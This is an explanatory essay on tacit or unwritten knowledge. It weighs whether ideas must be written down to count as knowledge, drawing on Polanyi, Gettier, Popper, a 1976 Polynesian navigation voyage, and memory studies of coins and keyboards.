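# Unwritten Knowledge, Mere Ideas and the Measurement of Human Expertise

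## What does it mean to say that someone knows something nobody has written down?

Unwritten knowledge is knowledge that people hold and use but that no document contains. Philosophers, sociologists and management researchers mostly call it "tacit knowledge", a term from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known statement of the idea is in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which proposes to rethink human knowledge from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Writers on laboratories, hospitals and firms have since used the phrase to support the view that experienced people carry much of their expertise in their heads.

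People disagree about whether unwritten expertise counts as knowledge. Suppose one cheesemaker has run the vats at a dairy for thirty years. An admirer says that she knows a great deal that is in no textbook or company manual, and that the dairy will lose it when she retires. A sceptic replies that she may well have views about milk, and some of them may be right, but they are only ideas for now because nobody has written them down or tested them. The two could argue for a long time without settling the question, because "knowledge" and "unwritten" both have more than one meaning.

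### Knowledge, belief and luck

Believing something, in the sense philosophers use here, means having settled the question in one's own mind. A spectator who thinks the home team will probably win does not yet believe outright that it will. People can entertain an idea without believing it, and knowledge requires more than belief.

The textbook account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out, has three conditions. A person S knows that P if and only if:

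1. P is true;
2. S believes that P;
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The truth condition requires that a belief be true, whether or not anyone can show that it is. If a tossed coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it is still true that it landed heads. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who feels certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if the coin does land tails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Bertrand Russell, Keith Lehrer and Marshall Swain making the same point.

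Most epistemologists call a belief "justified" if it has adequate support. The word is slightly unfortunate, because it suggests that the believer has already defended the belief. Few people have ever tried to justify the belief that five plus five is ten, and many wouldn't know how to begin, but they know it. So the cheesemaker's silence does not by itself count against her, though the sceptic can still fairly ask what supports her beliefs.

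A true belief with good support can still fall short of knowledge. The standard demonstration is a three-page paper by the American philosopher Edmund Gettier, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Gettier imagined that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. From this, Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. He believes his conclusion, it is true, and he has strong evidence for it. Yet he does not know it, because it is true on account of the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

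The example works because good evidence can support a falsehood (that Jones will get the job), and a person who reasons correctly from that falsehood can still reach a truth by accident. Nearly all epistemologists accept that cases like this refute the three-part account. They have proposed many repairs, but none has won wide acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the "traditional" account was never very traditional, since its twentieth-century critics were the main ones to spell it out.

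We can give a working definition of knowledge without choosing between the repairs. Knowledge is a grasp of how things are, or of how to do something, that is correct and not correct by luck. (Whether knowing how to do something belongs under the same heading is disputed.) A mere idea is a thought, hunch or belief that may be true but does not yet have what would make it knowledge. Such an idea can become knowledge without its content changing. For example, a driver who wonders whether her left rear tyre is losing air has a mere idea. If she measures the pressure twice, two days apart, and finds that it has dropped, she knows that the tyre is losing air.

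Skill is a learned ability to succeed at a kind of task reliably and under control, across varied conditions, so a single bullseye doesn't show that an archer is skilled. Expertise is the combination of knowledge and skill that puts someone well above most others in the same kind of work. Neither definition includes years of service. Expertise can affect how a person sees a problem as well as how often they solve it. *Tacit Knowledge*, Kingston's paper on how organisations capture what their staff know, cites a 1981 experiment in which physics students sorted problems into groups. The doctoral students sorted them by the physical principle involved, while the first-year undergraduates used surface features such as key words. The sceptic at the dairy can therefore grant that the cheesemaker has plenty of skill, since her cheese keeps coming out well, and still doubt that she has knowledge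 the textbooks lack.

### Why something might be unwritten

Knowledge often goes unwritten because nobody has bothered to write it down. Kingston has a category for knowledge that a person already holds in words or concepts and could write down at any time, but never has. His gardening example is the rule of thumb that you should water the plants if the topsoil is dry enough to crumble in your fingers. A colleague could write down a good deal of this knowledge in an afternoon.

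Sometimes people keep what they know secret. A secret recipe counts as unrecorded knowledge in the strict sense if the cook refuses to write it down, but not if a written copy is locked in a safe. Finding nothing in the published literature therefore does not show that the knowledge exists only in experts' heads, since they may have written it down privately.

People can also fail to notice what they know. Kingston retells a story from the journalist Malcolm Gladwell about professional tennis players who said they hit a topspin forehand by rolling the wrist and racquet over the ball. Video showed that they rolled the racquet only after hitting the ball, so they could play the shot but were wrong about how they did it.

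People can also have factual knowledge without noticing it, though it is disputed whether such cases meet the belief condition. In a 1966 example by the philosopher Colin Radford, Albert takes a quiz on English history. Asked when Queen Elizabeth died, he correctly answers 1603 but thinks he is guessing. He also gets most of the other questions right, so he evidently learned these dates at some point and remembered them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some critics reply that he believes it tacitly, and others that he is too unsure to know it.

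Some knowledge may not go into words at all. A plausible candidate is wheel tapping, a largely obsolete railway job in which a worker struck each wheel with a long-handled hammer and listened for the sound of a crack. Kingston describes this sort of knowledge as very hard to verbalise, but does not call it impossible. A document can also hold more than words, so a manual for wheel tappers could come with recordings of intact and cracked wheels. Faces, too, can be easier to record than to describe. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that any description we can give of a person usually fits millions of others. He also noted that Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only on seeing a film of him walking about. Polanyi used the case to show how delicate recognition is, but it also shows that the film captured something the photographs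 did not, and a stranger who watched it would have a fair chance of picking the man out.

"Unrecordable" is therefore best kept for knowledge that no document could pass on to a competent reader. Calling knowledge unrecordable is a much stronger claim than calling it unrecorded, and does not follow from it. Knowledge that is unwritten because of neglect, secrecy or inattention could still be recorded, if not by the holder then by someone watching. The sociologist Harry Collins divides the cases more finely into several kinds of tacit knowledge, but most of the confusion comes from mixing up unrecorded and unrecordable knowledge.

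We also have to rule out that instructions failed because the person who wrote them lacked the necessary knowledge. Henry Bessemer sold licences for his steelmaking process in the nineteenth century, but the buyers could not make it work. According to Kingston, the licensees were using iron with different levels of impurities, and Bessemer could not find a workable solution despite much experimenting. On this reading, the instructions were incomplete because Bessemer himself did not know what was missing, although people sometimes tell the story as one about an inventor who knew more than he could say.

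### How "tacit" came to mean both

Polanyi's 1962 paper makes a modest claim and an ambitious one. The modest claim starts with a cyclist who keeps her balance with no idea, or quite the wrong idea, of how she does it. Polanyi anticipated the reply that a researcher might find out how she does it. He agreed that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts involved, but answered that before the study the cyclist knew how to perform them and could not tell what they were. This claim is about one person at one time, so it would still hold if somebody else published a full account the next year.

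The ambitious claim is that such accounts always fall short. Nobody acquires a skill just by learning its fragments, Polanyi argued, because the learner also has to discover the knack of coordinating them, and no instruction does that part for the learner. Elsewhere he gave the physics of cycling as an example. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each turn the cyclist makes is inversely proportional to the square of her speed:

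curvature ∝ 1 / speed²

A cyclist travelling twice as fast needs a quarter of the curvature to correct the same lean. This rule has been in print for decades, but it is of little use to a child on a wobbling bicycle. So a written account can correctly explain how a skill works without teaching the reader to perform it. The example does not show whether a better document could teach it.

Polanyi also wrote that some knowledge is "unspecifiable in a stronger sense". He had in mind an experiment in which subjects learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitches by amplifying the muscles' electrical currents a millionfold, so somebody else could record even what the subjects could not specify.

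Polanyi eventually extended the term "tacit knowing" to all understanding, because he held that no statement carries conviction unless someone understands it, and that understanding is tacit. He may be right, but in this sense reading a railway timetable involves tacit knowing as much as tapping wheels does, so the term no longer identifies anything that experts have and documents lack. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi was wrong to think all his cases share a common pattern.

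Later writers widened the gap between the two claims. Polanyi's cyclist cannot at present put her knowledge into words. By the 2000s, people were applying "tacit" to best practice and experience in general and calling part of it "unrecordable", as Kingston shows from one company's website. Kingston points out that this is hard to reconcile with the usual advice to share tacit knowledge through conversation, since people can write down whatever they can discuss in words. He is mostly right, but his objection does not cover the pointing, demonstrating and correcting that people also do when they talk side by side.

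The most influential version is in *The Knowledge-Creating Company*, a 1995 book by the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi. They argued that firms create knowledge by "converting" it between tacit and explicit forms. Their main example is the Home Bakery, a bread-making machine that the Japanese company Matsushita launched in 1987. An early prototype made poor bread, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel to learn how he kneaded. After many failures, she described his technique as a "twisting stretch". The engineers, some of whom had gone to the hotel to knead dough, added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back as the propeller turned. After a year of trial and error, the machine reproduced the baker's stretching technique, and the team wrote the specifications into a manual.

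Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, objects that none of the baker's tacit knowledge was converted. Following Polanyi, he argues that a skilled person relies on countless details while attending to something else, as a carpenter relies on the feel of the hammer while watching the nail. If Tanaka had turned her attention to those details, she would have been thinking about kneading, which is a different activity from kneading. Anything she said afterwards would cover only the technical part of the skill, and the rest would show only in the bread she made. Tsoukas sees the phrase "twisting stretch" as a reminder that draws people's attention to something in their own practice.

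Tsoukas's argument about attention soundly shows that nobody can knead normally and study every detail of the kneading at the same moment. But a bystander with a camera could study those details, and so could Tanaka the next morning. Tsoukas also needs to show that their account must leave out something a competent reader would need. He supports that claim with quotations from Polanyi and the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, not with a case in which someone tried to write such an account.

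The bread machine is not good evidence for conversion either. Gourlay, who reviewed the evidence for each type of conversion, notes that the illustration of passing on practical know-how is a story about this machine. In that story, the phrase was not enough without hands-on work with the dough. Nonaka and von Krogh (2009), in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, a reply to the critics, place tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum and count both "unarticulated" knowledge and knowledge tied to the senses as tacit. Their term therefore still covers both knowledge that is merely unrecorded and knowledge that may be unrecordable. The case supports the fairly small claim that one feature of the baker's kneading was unrecorded but recordable. The team had not identified this feature, but after working beside him they could name it and build for it. The story does not show whether the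 baker also knew something that no document could convey, because it includes nobody who worked from the manual alone.

### Written or unwritten, known or not

Whether something is written and whether it is knowledge are different questions, and crossing them gives four combinations.

| | Knowledge | Mere idea |
|---|---|---|
| **Written** | The boiling point of water at sea level, in a school textbook | The theory in a printed treatise on phlogiston |
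| **Unwritten** | A commuter's awareness of which train door stops nearest her exit | A passing hunch that the neighbours are about to move |

Chemists once supposed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, so a treatise on it is a written mistake, however careful its author. Writing something down does not make it knowledge, and the sceptic at the dairy need not claim that it does. He can say instead that the commuter's cell in the table is empty, because her opinion about the train door is a mere idea until she has written it down and somebody has checked it. Writing would then be necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. Drawing a table does not refute him, but the three textbook conditions for knowledge do not directly support him either, since none of them mentions a document. He would have to argue that nobody can meet one of them, presumably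 the justification condition, without a document.

The argument at the dairy also mixes together three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether unwritten knowledge is possible at all. This is largely a philosophical question, and one clear example would settle it, provided the example really is knowledge. The second is whether a particular field has any, which depends on the field. Its practitioners might have many unwritten opinions but no unwritten knowledge, or everything they know might already be in the handbooks. The third is how much a particular person has, which has to be measured. Someone could have very little even in a field where others have a lot.

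If the cheesemaker has unwritten knowledge of her trade, then such knowledge is possible and the trade has some, but neither of these facts shows that she has it. Her admirer tends to conclude that she in particular knows a great deal because people can know more than they can tell. The sceptic makes the opposite mistake, concluding that her opinions contain no knowledge because there is no test of them.

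## Does an idea have to be written down before it can count as knowledge?

The sceptic at the dairy thinks that the cheesemaker's opinions remain mere ideas until somebody writes them down and checks them. This is the writing requirement, and its defenders tend to shift between claims of very different strength. The strictest is that an idea isn't knowledge until somebody has written it down. A weaker one is that somebody must be able to write it down, even if nobody has. The weakest is that trying to write an idea down is a good test of whether its owner knows what she thinks she knows. This last claim could be excellent advice for students even if the strictest one is false.

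### Why state an idea at all?

The best argument for the requirement comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper (1972), in *Objective Knowledge*, usually meant by "human knowledge" the sort that a library can store and a university can teach. He compared it to honey, which bees make, store and eat, each bee living partly on what others have produced. People live on one another's theories in a similar way, except that they also criticise them, alter them and often demolish them. Popper summed up the growth of knowledge in a short schema:

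P1 → TT → EE → P2

A person starts from a problem (P1), proposes a tentative theory (TT) and tries to eliminate its errors (EE), mainly through critical discussion. This usually raises a new problem (P2), and the process begins again.

People can only criticise a theory they have access to. In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) separated people's mental processes ("world 2") from the products of human minds, such as theories, symphonies and plans ("world 3"). He argued that as long as a thought is only a mental process, it is part of the thinker, who cannot easily criticise it. Putting it into language makes it "a possible object of criticism". It can then contradict other statements and have consequences its author never considered. Einstein, for example, published special relativity in 1905 and only afterwards found that E = mc² followed from it. Other people can also work on a stated idea,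 even if they had no part in producing it.

This is a good argument for getting the cheesemaker to talk. Nobody can disagree with her feeling that the evening milk needs longer to set until she puts it into words. If she says that it takes ten minutes longer than the morning milk, a colleague can time both and find out whether she is right.

But the argument doesn't show that an idea must be written down to count as knowledge. Popper wrote about putting thoughts into language, and a spoken sentence does that as well as a written one. He also said only that people cannot "easily" criticise a thought they have not formulated. More importantly, his objective knowledge includes false theories. He held that all theories are tentative, so the treatise on phlogiston belongs to world 3 as fully as a modern chemistry textbook does. Being in world 3 therefore doesn't distinguish knowledge from a mere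 idea. Popper also accepted that people have knowledge in their heads, which he called knowledge "in the subjective sense", though he took little further interest in it.

The philosopher Susan Haack (2019), in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, written in 1980, thinks this lack of interest damaged Popper's theory. He wanted to explain how mistakes in science are made and learned from, but he left out the scientists who make them and do the learning. Haack contrasts him with Polanyi, who stressed that a scientist must judge whether an awkward result refutes a theory or is probably an undiagnosed experimental error. Polanyi thought no formal rule could settle this. If he was right, even the criticism of written theories depends on judgement that the critics have not written down.

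### A paragraph in half an hour

Thomas Basbøll, who teaches academic writing, offers a practical version of the requirement. If a scholar knows something today, he suggests, she can write a paragraph about it tomorrow in under thirty minutes. The paragraph should support, elaborate or defend a single claim in at least six sentences and at most 200 words. To write it, she has to work out where her reader will have trouble. A claim that is hard to believe needs evidence, one that is hard to understand needs definitions, and one the reader already rejects needs answers to objections. Basbøll sets a time limit because anyone can produce a paragraph given unlimited time.

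The test requires only the ability to write the paragraph, so the paragraph need not exist. Basbøll also applies the test only to academic knowledge. He can imagine a master carpenter who cannot read or write, but he considers an illiterate scholar a contradiction in terms. Presumably, then, he would not expect the cheesemaker to be able to write a paragraph.

Psychologists have good evidence that people often can't tell how much they understand just by asking themselves, so such a test could be useful. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) named the "illusion of explanatory depth" in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, which reported their experiments. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on memory and the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how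 well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four. Next they answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than they had at the start.

The size of the illusion depends on the subject. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. People may not have the illusion at all about procedures. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which people who explained how to make chocolate chip cookies did not rate their understanding lower afterwards. This suggests that people who say they know how to bake something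 are mostly right.

It is also somewhat unclear what the falling ratings measure. Meyers and colleagues asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the other five devices as well as for the one they had explained. In a second experiment, with 327 people, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as those of people who had explained a device. In a third experiment, with 264 people and added topics such as snow and immigration, trying to explain a zipper could lower people's ratings of how well they understood snow. A lower rating is therefore weak evidence of a gap in that particular piece of knowledge. Part of the drop comes from people becoming more modest about their understanding in general, and part from being asked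 the same question twice.

Part of the effect may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who is trying to pair a phone with a speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants operating instructions, not an account of short-range radio. Someone who rates her understanding of can openers highly may be thinking of all the cans she has opened. She does know how to use one, even though she cannot explain the mechanism. But misreading cannot be the whole explanation, because ratings still fell when Meyers and colleagues told participants in their second experiment that "understanding" meant being able to explain the causal chain.

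The experiments therefore support asking people to explain mechanisms that they claim to understand. They do not show that writing an explanation is better than saying it aloud, because they compared explaining with not explaining.

### What changes on Tuesday?

The strict claim that knowledge must actually have been written down has a simple problem with timing. Suppose a navigator sails between two islands by a star path, a sequence of stars that rise one after another at the same point on the horizon. She steers by each star while it is low and switches to the next when it has climbed too high. She learned the path from her aunt and has used it for years. On Tuesday, she writes it down for the first time.

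Suppose a navigator writes down a star path on Tuesday. The stars rose in the same places on Monday, and she believed the same things about them for the same reasons, which were her aunt's teaching and all the voyages on which the path had worked. If she knows the path on Tuesday evening, then she knew it on Monday, because the only new thing is a piece of paper. She would not stop knowing the way if rain ruined the paper on Wednesday, as she would if knowledge had to be written down. The same argument applies to somebody who knows where she keeps her scissors.

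The sceptic could reply that writing improves a person's reasons. For example, the navigator might notice as she writes that she has been putting two stars in the wrong order. But this improvement would come from going over the sequence carefully, and she might have caught the same mistake while reciting it to her brother.

He could also say that other people can now inspect what she believes, which was Popper's concern. This is true and matters to the rest of the crew, but it does not affect whether the navigator herself knew the path. People also ordinarily call something "known to science" or "known to the firm" only once it has spread within the group. But the crew gain nothing from the paper until somebody reads it, and she could have told them the path aloud instead.

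The sceptic's better reply is that he asked for both writing and checking. Suppose a second navigator takes the paper to sea and confirms that the first star rises where it should. She has to see the star rise and know that it has risen. If her observation doesn't count as knowledge until she has logged it and somebody else has checked the log, then that person's finding also needs a log and a checker, and nobody ever completes a check. So the sceptic has to accept at some point that somebody knows something unwritten. He can still insist on checking, but he no longer has a reason to insist that it go through a document, and the first navigator's own voyages were checks of a kind.

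The timing argument shows that the navigator knew the path on both Monday and Tuesday or on neither day. It doesn't show which, because she could have been lucky every time, so the sceptic can fairly ask for a real case.

### Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments

In 1976 the Polynesian Voyaging Society sailed *Hōkūleʻa*, a replica of an ancient double-hulled canoe, from Hawaii to Tahiti. The society wanted to show that the two-way voyages celebrated in Hawaiian oral tradition were possible in such a canoe without instruments. Finney (1992), who was one of the crew, explains in *1976 Hawai‘i to Tahiti and Back* that none of the organisers could confidently recreate the old methods, and they knew of no traditional navigator elsewhere in Polynesia who could do the job. So they recruited Mau Piailug from Satawal, a Micronesian atoll where people still commonly practised long-distance navigation.

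The route was difficult because Tahiti lies some 500 miles east of Maui in longitude, while the trade winds blow from the north-east above the equator and from the south-east below it, and the current usually runs west. The canoe had to get as far east as possible early on and then try not to drift back. Piailug used the rising points of the stars as a compass, helped by the sun, the moon and the ocean swells. He tracked the canoe's progress by dead reckoning, estimating its position from the course and distance already sailed. He did this in his head by picturing how the bearings of island groups on either side of the route changed as the canoe moved. He planned to reach one of the atolls at the western edge of the Tuamotu islands and make the short crossing to Tahiti from there.

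The canoe left Maui on 1 May. It was becalmed for a week, then met headwinds that could have pushed it too far west. Solid cloud hid the sky for days at a time, but Finney reports that Piailug still held the course and kept track of where they were. He knew from small white terns that land was near before anyone could see it. The crew sighted the atoll of Mataiva on 1 June and reached Tahiti on 4 June.

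According to The Attic's *Star of Joy* (2023), a popular account, Piailug's father and grandfather taught him to navigate, and he learned more on solo voyages between islands. None of this knowledge came from a manual. He was also not repeating a memorised passage, since Maui Now reports that no voyaging canoe had sailed this one in about 600 years.

It is much more plausible that Piailug knew what he was doing, and knew where he was, than that he was lucky. Luck could in principle explain one successful crossing, especially as he was aiming for a group of atolls and not a single island. But it is hard to see how luck would keep a canoe on course for a month, through calms, headwinds and overcast days. The methods also had a long record on Satawal.

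The voyage shows that a person can acquire and use this kind of knowledge without going through a text. It does not show that the knowledge could not be written down, and some of it was already in print. David Lewis, who was also in the crew, had published *We, the Navigators*, a book on traditional Pacific navigation, in 1972, and its second edition includes an account of Piailug's work on this crossing.

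The crew sailed home with modern navigation because Piailug had flown back to Micronesia. According to the crew lists, everyone on the return leg except the captain was new, so their use of modern navigation is not evidence that his knowledge could not be learned by sailing with him.

The story does give a strong practical reason to write things down, because oral knowledge can disappear within a generation or two. According to the Polynesian Voyaging Society's *The Story of Hōkūleʻa*, no navigator from the voyagers' own culture was left. The tradition resumed in Hawaii because Nainoa Thompson, who had sailed on the return leg, eventually persuaded Piailug to break with custom and teach an outsider, as the National Library of Medicine's *The Legacy Continues* recounts. But this reason for recording what people know makes sense only if they know it before anyone records it.

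### Two complaints about documents

Some writers have thought that relying on writing can leave people with less knowledge. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of the god Theuth, who presents writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus predicts that people will stop exercising their memories and rely on marks outside themselves, and that they will read a great deal and seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text finds only the same words again, and that a text needs its author to defend it. Plato presumably saw some value in documents, since he put these arguments in writing.

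Fixed words are easier to criticise, as Popper says, because the author cannot quietly change what she said. They are also easier to misunderstand, as Socrates says, because she is not there to correct the reader. Thamus's worry also has some modern support. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may overrate their understanding partly because they believe they "know" whatever they could easily look up. If so, the existence of documents helps create the false confidence that a test like Basbøll's is supposed to expose.

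The information scientist T. D. Wilson (2002), in *The nonsense of 'knowledge management'*, went further and argued that documents never contain knowledge. He was criticising the management fashion for storing employees' knowledge in databases. Wilson defined knowledge as what we know, which involves understanding and exists only in minds. When people try to express it, they produce messages, which are only information until somebody understands them. On this view, the written column in any table of knowledge would be empty, and no idea could meet the sceptic's requirement that knowledge be written down.

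Most of Wilson's disagreement with Popper is over the meaning of "knowledge", and Haack's distinction between two senses of the word resolves it. Knowledge in the "state" sense is somebody's condition of knowing, while knowledge in the "content" sense is what they know. A library contains only the second kind. Wilson also claims that the knowledge a reader builds from a message can never be exactly the same as the writer's, because each of them fits it into different prior understanding. That may be true of everything surrounding a fact, but it is less convincing for the fact itself, since someone who reads the boiling point of water and someone who measures it can know the same thing. And because Wilson counts speech and gestures as messages too, his argument gives no reason to think that an apprentice receives something a reader cannot.

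His more helpful point is that people often find out what they know only when they need it. A navigator who can't recall a sign of land during half an hour at a desk might remember it on seeing the right kind of bird.

### How much of the requirement is left

The strict claim fails for every kind of knowledge, because the timing argument applies equally to a date, a star path and the way to the kitchen. At most, writing is one way for a group to learn what one of its members already knows.

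The claim that knowledge must be writable is harder to dismiss. The navigator's star path could already have been written down on Monday, so the timing argument doesn't refute the claim. Piailug is no counterexample either, since others have described a good deal of his method. If the knower must be able to do the writing, the claim is too strong, because Polanyi's cyclist could ride without being able to explain correctly how she balanced. If anyone may do it, the claim is plausible for knowledge of facts, because someone who knows that a certain star rises over the island knows something that can be stated. But then it gives no reason to deny that the cheesemaker's opinion about the evening milk is knowledge, since that opinion can be written down too. For practical abilities, the claim is doubtful in either form. Finney sets out Piailug's strategy in a few sentences, but a reader could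 not safely navigate to Tahiti with those sentences alone.

Writing is still a good test of whether someone knows an explanation or an argument, because people overrate themselves most on these, and being able to give the reasons is a large part of what they claim to know. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a person can write a clear explanation of a false theory, as a chemist could once have done with phlogiston. The test is much less useful for procedures, where people already judge their own knowledge fairly accurately, and for anything that depends on recognising a swell or the feel of a curd. If the cheesemaker cannot explain why the evening milk sets more slowly, she probably doesn't know why, but she may still know that it does, which can be checked by timing the milk as it sets.

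## What does familiarity with one's own home show?

Someone who has lived in the same house for years knows a lot about it that isn't written down. She knows that the third stair from the top creaks, that the cutlery drawer sticks unless she lifts it slightly, and where to find the landing light switch in the dark. Anyone can compare this example with their own home, whereas few people can judge whether a navigator knows a route across an ocean. People are also less likely to romanticise knowledge of a house than knowledge of the sea.

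### The creaking stair

The sceptic's view, put as a slogan, is that whatever nobody has written down is only an idea. This is a claim about everything unwritten, so one counterexample refutes it. The stair is a counterexample:

1. The stair does creak, so the resident's belief is true.
2. She believes that it creaks. She steps over it when the children are asleep, and she would say why if anyone asked.
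3. Her belief has good support, because she has heard the creak hundreds of times and always from that stair.
4. She is not right by luck. If a carpenter fixed the stair, she would notice within a day or two and change her mind.
5. Nobody has ever written any of this down.

She therefore knows something unwritten, and the slogan is false.

The resident tests the stair whenever she uses it, just as the navigator tested her star path on her voyages, and neither needs to keep a log. This answers a sceptic who might object to the third step of the argument because nobody has tested the stair.

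He could also insist that she merely has an idea that the stair creaks, but then he would have to say the same about where the bathroom is. "Only an idea" would then no longer be much of a criticism of the cheesemaker, whose opinions about milk might be as reliable as her opinion about where the bathroom is.

The example supports the cheesemaker's admirer less than she might hope. Suppose the resident spends five minutes writing a card about the stair, the drawer and the switch for a friend who is coming to look after the house. With the card, the friend can creep downstairs silently on the first night. These facts were unrecorded only because nobody had needed a record. To show that some of the resident's knowledge is unrecordable, the admirer would have to find something the friend could not learn from any card.

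### Hearing the creak and reaching for the switch

One candidate is the resident's direct experience of the house. In *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* (1910–11), Russell said that a person is acquainted with an object when she is "directly aware of the object itself", and he distinguished this awareness from making a judgement about the object. He added that she remains acquainted with it while thinking about something else, as long as it has been before her mind and will be again when the occasion arises.

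Russell's examples of acquaintance are narrower than the everyday phrase "I know this house" suggests. He thought that people are acquainted with colours and noises, which he called sense-data, and with some general concepts. He did not think they are acquainted with physical objects or, as Wahl confirms in *Knowledge by description*, with other people. In Russell's sense, the resident is acquainted with the creak, but she knows the stair only by description, as the thing that makes that noise.

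The card can describe the creak, but a friend who has only read the description has not heard it. A phone recording would supply most of what the words leave out, and the friend could get the rest by treading on the stair once. Acquaintance also does little to answer the sceptic. Hearing a noise is not a judgement, so it is neither true nor false, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is knowledge or a mere idea. In a passage from *The Problems of Philosophy* quoted in McGinn's *Knowledge of Things*, Russell called acquaintance "logically independent of knowledge of truths", but added that it would be rash to assume people ever have acquaintance without some knowledge of truths. The resident has both, and it is the truth about the stair that refutes the slogan.

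The other candidate is habit. The resident reaches for the light switch without thinking, and this habit is separate from her belief about where the switch is. If an electrician moves the switch to the other side of the door, she knows at once, but she may keep reaching for the old spot for weeks. The card gives the friend the fact without the habit, so the friend will fumble a little. Whether such a habit is a kind of knowledge depends on what know-how is. Either way, the friend still gets the light on, and after a few nights of practice she will do it as smoothly as the resident.

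### How many windows?

There are also facts about the house that the resident has never thought about. In the 1960s the psychologist Roger Shepard pointed out that most people do not have a number ready when asked how many windows their home has. They say they picture the rooms one after another and count. Meudell (1971) timed people's answers and found that those who reported more windows took longer, as one would expect if they were counting on the spot.

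The timing does not show that people consult an inner picture, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether mental images are like pictures. Some people report no clear picture and count their kitchen cupboards by remembering what is in each, but they too have to work out the answer.

A person can already hold a belief without thinking about it, or she can merely be ready to form the belief when the question comes up. The philosopher Robert Audi drew this distinction in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the first case with Harry, who believes plaid ties are hideous even though the thought rarely crosses his mind. The resident's belief about the stair is of this kind. She probably formed her belief that she has eleven windows only when someone asked, though she already had everything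 she needed to form it.

There is no sharp line between believing something and being able to work it out. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that people implicitly believe whatever they could swiftly derive from what they explicitly believe. But swiftness is a matter of degree. Taking half a minute to count the windows in one's home seems too slow, while the owner of a flat with two windows might answer at once. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* argues that there are real "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that she lacks it.

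This matters to anyone trying to find out what an experienced person knows. An interviewer who writes down "eleven windows" may have prompted the resident to produce that knowledge rather than extracted something she already knew. There is also no definite number of things that she knows about her house. If being able to answer readily counts as knowing, there is no end to the facts she knows, such as that the house has more windows than outside doors, fewer than forty cupboards, fewer than forty-one, and so on.

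An answer that she works out in this way can also be wrong, for instance if she forgets the little window in the larder.

### Pennies and keyboards

Psychologists have found that people can be bad at describing things they have seen or used thousands of times. In *Long-Term Memory for a Common Object* (1979), Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams asked 20 American adults to draw both sides of a one-cent coin from memory. They scored eight features, such as the date and the word "Liberty". The median participant put only three of the eight in the right place. In another experiment, people looked at 15 drawings of the coin, only one of them accurate, and fewer than half picked the right one.

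People can also be consistently wrong. Jones (1990) had people draw British coins at a time when the Queen's head faced right on all of them. Only a minority drew her facing right, fewer than the half expected from guessing.

*On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins* compared participants' memory of the ordinary penny with their memory of a liberty dime, which they did not know. After studying the dime for one minute, they recalled it better than the penny. Later work found the same advantage even when participants were tested on the dime a week after studying it. Coins are therefore not especially hard to remember, but years of handling one evidently teach people less about its design than one minute of deliberate study.

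A likely reason is that shoppers have no use for the penny's design. Someone can spend pennies all her life without finding out that she is wrong about which way Lincoln faces, but a resident who is wrong about which stair creaks will find out when she wakes the children. So thirty years in a house is poor evidence that she knows how many balusters the staircase has, but much better evidence that she knows which stair creaks.

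Typing complicates this explanation, because typists do find out when they hit the wrong key. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested what skilled typists could report about the layout. In the main test, described by the lead author's university (Vanderbilt University, 2013), 100 students and local residents took a short typing test, then had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a drawing of a blank keyboard. On average they typed 72 words a minute with 94 per cent accuracy, but placed only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly. Typists did better when asked about one particular key, but their accuracy of 79 per cent was still well below their accuracy when typing.

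Long experience seems to have added almost nothing to what typists could report. In a further experiment, 24 skilled typists learned the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. They could then place an average of 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard. Snyder and colleagues found no difference between their knowledge of the two layouts, although the typists had used Dvorak for about two hours and their usual layout for about 12 years. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but it is unlikely to have missed a large one.

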